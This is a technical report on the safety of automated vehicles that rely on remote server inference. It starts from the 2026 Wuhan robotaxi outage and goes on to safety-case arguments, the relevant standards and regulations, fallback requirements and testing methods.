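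The largest case happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 pm about stationary cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Reuters (2026) cites a traffic police officer as saying that at least 100 cars stopped, and the police blamed a "system failure". The cars did not pull over, and Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) describes some standing in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides. Videos showed rear-end collisions, though police reported no injuries. The Republic reports that some passengers were too frightened to get out in the middle of an elevated ring road, and Gioino reports that some sat there for up to two hours.

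Baidu has not explained the cause of the Wuhan outage, and the evidence suggests a lost connection but does not prove it. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, spoke to a passenger whose car played a message about a "network issue" after half an hour. In the same article, Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thinks a lost connection between the cars and the central system is more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. The Chinese site FintecDaily reports a passenger's account that the screen showed a fault in the driving system while customer service mentioned a network failure. A commentary on the news site ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped under their minimal-risk rule, but names no source.

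At least some of the cars could apparently still drive. The passenger in Wang's article said that his car left the main carriageway once the emergency call system had responded. If so, the car could have reached a safer place while it was cut off, but did not.

A few weeks later the Chinese government stopped issuing new permits for automated driving, according to Gioino. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that permits were available again by July. Apollo Go returned to three outlying districts of Wuhan in August, ifeng reported. FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or what it had changed, so other operators cannot check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

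## The safety case for a vehicle that uses remote inference

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a robotaxi can carry passengers in one city at up to 50 km/h without unreasonable risk. Engineers break this into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with a test result, a calculation or a failure rate.

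The safety case for a vehicle that uses remote inference depends on whether the onboard system can drive safely by itself. If it can, engineers mainly have to show that the remote answers do no harm. Otherwise, the safety case must also cover the mobile network and the servers.

### Safety goals and failure targets

Engineers list the hazards and write a safety goal for each, such as braking for a person in the vehicle's path. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, grades each goal from A to D (the strictest) by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. Braking and steering goals tend to get a strict grade in a driverless vehicle because nobody on board can take over.

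The standard also defines a fault-tolerant time, which runs from a fault to the moment it could cause a hazardous event if nothing intervened. Suppose a car's connection fails at 50 km/h just as a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², it has to start within 0.45 seconds to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Ulm University's car needs up to 0.92 seconds to react when a hazard appears at the worst moment of a lost connection, and with that delay it would hit the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. Running its onboard planner in every cycle would cut the reaction time to about 0.42 seconds, which is just fast enough. Otherwise the car would have to slow to 41 km/h wherever a person could appear that close.

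For level D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. A network that delivers 99.999% of answers on time still causes 0.36 misses an hour, which is 36 million times that rate, but the two rates measure different things. A miss is not a dangerous failure if the car can follow its last path for another second, and the target covers parts that break at random, not signals blocked by hills. It is fairer to compare the target with how often the car has neither a usable remote answer nor a working fallback for longer than the fault-tolerant time.

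### When the remote answer is optional

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The onboard system alone meets every safety goal | The whole test programme with the modem switched off |
| A remote answer never makes driving worse | The same programme with the remote model on, including wrong, old and missing answers; no test that the onboard system passed may fail |
| The switch finishes within the fault-tolerant time | Worst-case times for noticing the loss, switching and responding, on a busy onboard processor |
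| The fallback works when the link fails | Self-checks throughout the drive and a failure rate for the onboard computer |

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety goal between two independent parts and assign the full safety level to one of them. If the onboard system alone meets the requirements of level D, the strictest level, the carmaker does not need to establish a failure rate for the network. Because the two parts must be independent, preparing uploads must not slow the onboard model, and a remote answer must not reach the brakes unchecked.

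The claim that a remote answer never makes driving worse is the hardest to support. The MUFASA framework from Ulm checks the server's object tracks directly for invented objects but not for missing ones, because a detection without a track may be sensor noise, as Dehler and colleagues explain. It detects a missing object only if the planned path runs into it. The framework also assumes that the onboard software can handle every driving situation. The carmaker still has to prove this separately, as it is the first claim in the table.

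An idle fallback can also break without anyone noticing. Suppose the onboard computer fails silently once in a million hours and the connection drops 20 times an hour. The next drop comes about three minutes after the failure on average, and the car then has no driving software. This happens about once in a million hours, 100 times more often than the level D target. Frequent self-checks catch most silent failures, but the car still has to stop safely after finding one. The onboard computer therefore needs to be nearly as dependable as one in a car that never offloads.

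The calculated failure rate is much lower if the remote model backs up the onboard one, as in SoftBank's campus trial. If the onboard computer fails once in a million hours and the network is unavailable 1% of the time, both are down together about once in 100 million hours. This assumes that the failures are unrelated and that a server is ready immediately. Using the remote model as a backup also doesn't reduce the hardware needed onboard.

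### When the vehicle depends on the remote answer

Without an adequate fallback, the safety case needs to establish how often gaps in the answers occur, how long they last and how dangerous they are. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, suggests an overall limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. The figure is indicative, and manufacturers may justify another measure. It gives a rough bound on how dangerous a gap may be:

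permitted danger during gaps = overall limit × (share of the risk reserved for gaps / share of driving time spent in gaps)

If a carmaker allots a tenth of the allowed risk to connection gaps, and gaps make up 1% of driving time, the car can be ten times as dangerous during a gap as the overall limit allows on average. A 36-second tunnel once an hour accounts for the whole 1%. The chance of a fatal crash then has to stay below one in 100 million per passage, which is implausible for a car that cannot perceive the road.

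Road testing alone cannot easily prove such small figures. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 10 million hours, a fleet must drive about 30 million hours without the event. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis that each drive 14 hours a day would need nearly 18 months. Proving a rate ten times lower would take the same fleet almost 15 years.

Connection gaps are much more common than deaths, so a fleet could measure their rate within weeks and use simulation to estimate how many end in a crash. This safety case therefore needs failure rates for networks and servers. The results hold only for the roads, traffic and network settings that the fleet measured, and the carmaker does not control when an operator retunes a base station, a crowd fills a cell or a data centre loses power. Even a contract that promises 99.9% availability allows almost nine hours of outage a year,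 and a refund afterwards does not prevent a crash during an outage.

A second network helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each network's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that figure rises to about 0.11%. The safety case therefore needs evidence on shared towers, power supplies and cloud regions.

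A safety case that depends on remote inference is more plausible where stopping is safe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own parking space. It allows the system to use perception sensors installed in the car park for the driving task itself. It limits speed to 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. The manufacturer must ensure that external information stays available. At 30 km/h, a car that detects a lost link within half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres. At 10 km/h it needs 2 metres. Vehicles behind it are unlikely to be moving fast, so a simple onboard brake may be an adequate fallback. A similar argument could apply in ports and factories.

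### What the safety standards cover

Four standards bear on these arguments, but they focus on different kinds of hazard.

| Standard | Main subject | Computing outside the vehicle | Lost communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics installed in production vehicles | Outside its normal scope | Covers lost, late and corrupted messages between parts of a system |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, such as a detector that misses a pedestrian | Its methods suit a remote model's mistakes, but it gives no failure rates for networks | A coverage gap can count as a condition that triggers a hazard |
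| UL 4600 | The complete safety case for a vehicle without a human driver | Has a chapter on data and networking | The developer has to argue that the vehicle stays safe; there is no numerical limit |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI systems in road vehicles | Concentrates on AI inside the vehicle | Not a main subject |

A late or missing response from the remote server may not fit clearly under either ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. In a tunnel without antennas, the car lacks a driving decision even though no component has broken and the neural network has made no mistake. Engineers can treat this as a lost message under ISO 26262 or as a foreseeable road condition under ISO 21448. The safety case should do both, because the first leads to a fast timeout and the second to a rule about which roads the car may use.

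UL 4600 fits remote inference best because it requires a complete safety argument instead of prescribing a design. It sets no pass/fail threshold, so two developers could both follow it and accept very different outage rates, and a reviewer would have to judge which rate is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 can guide the evidence on training data and model errors, but even a better-trained network cannot send its outputs to the vehicle without a connection.

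### Rules for approving automated vehicles

The EU's 2022 regulation covers the problem most directly. It requires manufacturers to list the hardware and software outside the vehicle that the driving system needs. Their hazard analysis has to include lost connectivity and problems with off-board infrastructure, and the approval authority has to test some of these cases.

The regulation does not specify where the computers must be. It bars a remote person from driving the vehicle but does not bar a remote neural network from doing so. However, a car whose driving system fails must stop in the safest possible place given the surrounding traffic, normally without braking harder than 4 m/s². A car that gets all its perception from a server could not look for such a place during an outage. In practice, the rules therefore require some onboard perception on public roads.

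A manufacturer may also define the conditions in which its system operates, and could make mobile coverage one of them. The car would then have to anticipate leaving the covered area, for example by entering a tunnel, and stop before it does.

The European Commission also sets a time limit that would be hard to meet during a switch to the fallback. When another road user cuts in after being visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the formula allows 0.1 seconds to start emergency braking. In the shortest case, that leaves at most 0.82 seconds from first sight. The Ulm car normally responds in 0.45 seconds when offloading, which is fast enough, but after a lost link it can take up to 0.92 seconds. The real margin is smaller, because the car cannot always tell at first sight that someone is about to cut in.

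UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it was not yet in force in early December. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries with other systems, including the United States.

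The UN rules rely more on a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on fixed tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects UN vehicle-rule documents. This could allow a safety case for remote inference but gives authorities few criteria for judging it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists connectivity and remote assistance among the topics that the first versions of the rules do not address. The regulation uses "remote" 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The working group's final proposals for the next amendments are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

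GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposed explanation of remote support for tactical decisions, such as which lane to use, while the vehicle's own system performs the whole driving task. A large remote model that only suggests manoeuvres resembles this support, but a remote detector performs part of the driving task, so it would need a different justification.

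In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves the design in advance. The safety regulator, NHTSA, requested comments on a draft global regulation in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft requires a safety case, but each country decides whether to adopt the rules into its own law. According to Parsa and colleagues, existing American guidelines implicitly assume a self-contained vehicle.

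GlobalAutoRegs reports that China has described its national rule as based on the UN draft, with more detailed provisions. Unless those provisions add connectivity requirements, the rule has the same gap as the UN text.

### Remote driving as a precedent

The closest precedent is the set of rules for remote driving, in which a person in a control centre steers the vehicle over a mobile network, because the connection is part of the driving system. Germany's ordinance has applied since December 2025 (Bird & Bird, *Germany*). It requires a permit for each vehicle and safety documents for the complete remote-driving system (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), which consists of the vehicle, its control equipment, the control centre and the communication link (CMS, *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*). The ordinance runs for a limited trial period, during which authorities can adjust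 the requirements.

*Teleoperation Takes the Wheel*, by the equipment maker Soliton Systems, gives the maximum video delay as 200 ms. That is twice as long as a 100 ms driving loop, so the figure would not apply to a remote detector. The method is useful, though, because the authority examines the link together with the vehicle.

The Law Commission of England and Wales advised the UK government in *Remote Driving* (2023) to prohibit remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver is in the vehicle or the operator has special permission. It also recommended that remote drivers should not be liable for problems outside their control, such as a failed connection. Australia's National Transport Commission lists connectivity among the added risks of remote operation and proposes targeted rules for remote driving and remote assistance.

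Remote human drivers and remote neural networks both depend on the link, but a person drives one vehicle at a time, while one server may serve dozens. Issuing a permit for each vehicle would therefore not account for the risk that a single server fault stops them all.

### Who is responsible for the connection

The EU's rules make the manufacturer responsible for compliance. For valet parking, the European Commission makes the manufacturer solely responsible, even when others help to run the system. The manufacturer must also arrange for service providers and other partners in the driving system to follow suitable safety processes. It could recover money from a mobile operator after an outage, but it would still be responsible to the approval authority.

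If the vehicle cannot drive safely without the remote answer, the contracts would need to cover more than average speed and monthly availability. The carmaker would need logs of how long each gap lasted, advance notice of changes, and a right to test the service. A cloud provider can offer much of this for dedicated servers. A mobile operator has less reason to accept such terms, because its network serves millions of phones and it cannot predict every crowd or lorry that blocks a signal. If the vehicle can drive safely without the remote answer, the contracts matter less, because the safety argument holds even if the operator breaks every term.

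Parsa and colleagues propose that several vehicle operators share edge servers at existing mobile towers, much as phone companies share the towers. This would cut costs, but one failed site could affect several car brands, and possibly none of them would be allowed to fix it. An authority could assess the shared site once and publish the conditions for using it. According to the German parliament's Lobbyregister, the carmakers' association VDA has already argued for a similar approach to remote driving, in which control centres are approved separately.

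### Changes after approval

An operator can change the remote servers overnight without touching a vehicle. A new GPU, compiler or number format can change both how quickly answers arrive and what they are. In the Luxembourg tests, storing numbers with fewer bits made detection faster but less accurate. A mobile operator may also change its handover settings, and the carmaker might learn of this only when more answers arrive late.

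The EU regulation requires manufacturers to identify the approved driving software and to manage updates through a controlled process. Each recorded safety event must be traceable to the software version in use. For remote inference, that record should include the version of the model on the server that responded. If the operator updates its servers in stages, two consecutive responses may come from different versions. Each response should carry a version number, and the car should reject responses from versions the manufacturer has not released.

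The data recorder that the regulation requires is poorly suited to investigating late server responses. Its list of events includes collisions, emergency operations and requests to a remote operator, but not a lost connection itself. Its clock may also be off by a second either way. An investigator could not tell from its data whether the car braked half a second late because it was waiting for a server. Remote-inference vehicles need their own log of capture times, arrival times and switches to the fallback, with much finer timing.

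Fleet monitoring can quickly detect a change in timing. If one answer in 1,000 normally arrives late, a car receives about 36 late answers an hour, so a doubling should show up in the first few hours of a trial on a small group of cars. A decline in pedestrian recognition is much harder to detect, because few drives include a near miss. Before release, engineers should run every new model on the same recorded scenes as the old one and examine each pedestrian that only the old model found.

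A carmaker can update a remote model often if the vehicle can drive without it and onboard checks keep the vehicle safe whatever the model outputs. If the vehicle depends on the model's output, a new model, server type or network setting may invalidate the original safety evidence. The carmaker then has to limit updates or repeat part of the safety case for each one, which loses some of the update speed that makes remote models attractive.

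### Should certification require a local fallback?

Parsa and colleagues recommend requiring a fallback in the vehicle, so that losing the connection degrades its driving gradually rather than suddenly. They describe the possible ways of splitting the computing between the vehicle and the cloud as a certification ladder, where doing most of it in the cloud is more economical and doing more of it in the vehicle is safer. But the lowest rung they consider acceptable, uploading scene queries, would still fail during an outage.

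The strongest argument against requiring a fallback is that the rule would regulate equipment instead of total risk. Suppose a remote model makes a car 20% safer than the best affordable onboard system whenever the connection works, and the connection fails 0.1% of the time. The car is still safer overall if it is up to about 200 times as dangerous as the onboard system during the gaps. A costly fallback requirement could keep that car off the road and leave people in more dangerous ones. The VDA opposed prescribing particular technologies in the German remote-driving rules, and the UN approach also favours evidence about the complete system.

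Some railways already use radio-based signalling, which lets a train go only as far as its current permission allows and makes it brake if contact stays lost for too long. Stopping is safe there because the same signalling keeps other trains at a distance, but no such system keeps drivers at a distance from a stopped car.

The factor of 200 also allows less risk than it seems to. Applied to the EU's indicative limit, it permits one death per 50,000 hours of driving during connection gaps. A car without onboard perception would hit something far sooner, and stopping in a live lane is dangerous too. Outages also tend to coincide with crowds, turns and fleet-wide faults. The cost objection is weak, at least for the largest models, because a basic onboard computer costs only a small fraction as much as a full one.

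A rule could answer much of the objection by requiring that a vehicle on public roads be able to reach a safe stopping place from anywhere on its route without a connection. Carmakers could choose how to meet it, whether with a small neural network, lidar-based software or a limit on where the car drives. The rule could be simpler in car parks, ports and factories where an immediate stop is safe.

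### Testing the argument

The most useful test of an optional remote model is to run the whole test programme with the modem switched off. Testers should then repeat the programme with the remote model on and compare each scenario separately, because the average result can improve even if the vehicle fails a scenario it passed without the remote model.

Testers can replay real delays in a simulator using recorded network traces. A trace needs a reading every few milliseconds and must be recorded at the vehicle's upload rate, because a connection that carries 5 Mbps smoothly may fail at 25 Mbps. Testers also have to move each gap in the connection to the worst point in the scenario. If 20 gaps of 2.2 seconds occur in an hour and a hazard lasts 3 seconds, a gap overlaps the hazard by chance in only about one run in 35. Moving the start of the gap in steps of 0.1 seconds covers every overlap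 in about 52 runs. Each gap length needs its own set of runs, and so does a mixture of long and short gaps, since a controller that stays stable under either alone may become unstable under both.

On a test track, engineers can create outages with the real modem, server and brakes. They should cut the uplink while leaving the downlink working, deliver several outdated server responses at once, slow the server, and disable the onboard planner just before the link fails. Disconnecting a group of vehicles at once shows whether they block one another or overload the remote staff. The EU's rules let manufacturers use validated simulations, but not in place of the required physical tests.

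Tunnel routes test the handover, the map and the fallback together. Separate runs should have the car enter at the speed limit, in a traffic jam and behind a lorry that blocks the signal. In some runs, engineers should make the onboard planner fail its check, so that the car has to stop before the entrance. After 300 passages without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. To show a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 passages without a failure, so most of the evidence for such a low rate has to come from component failure rates and simulation.
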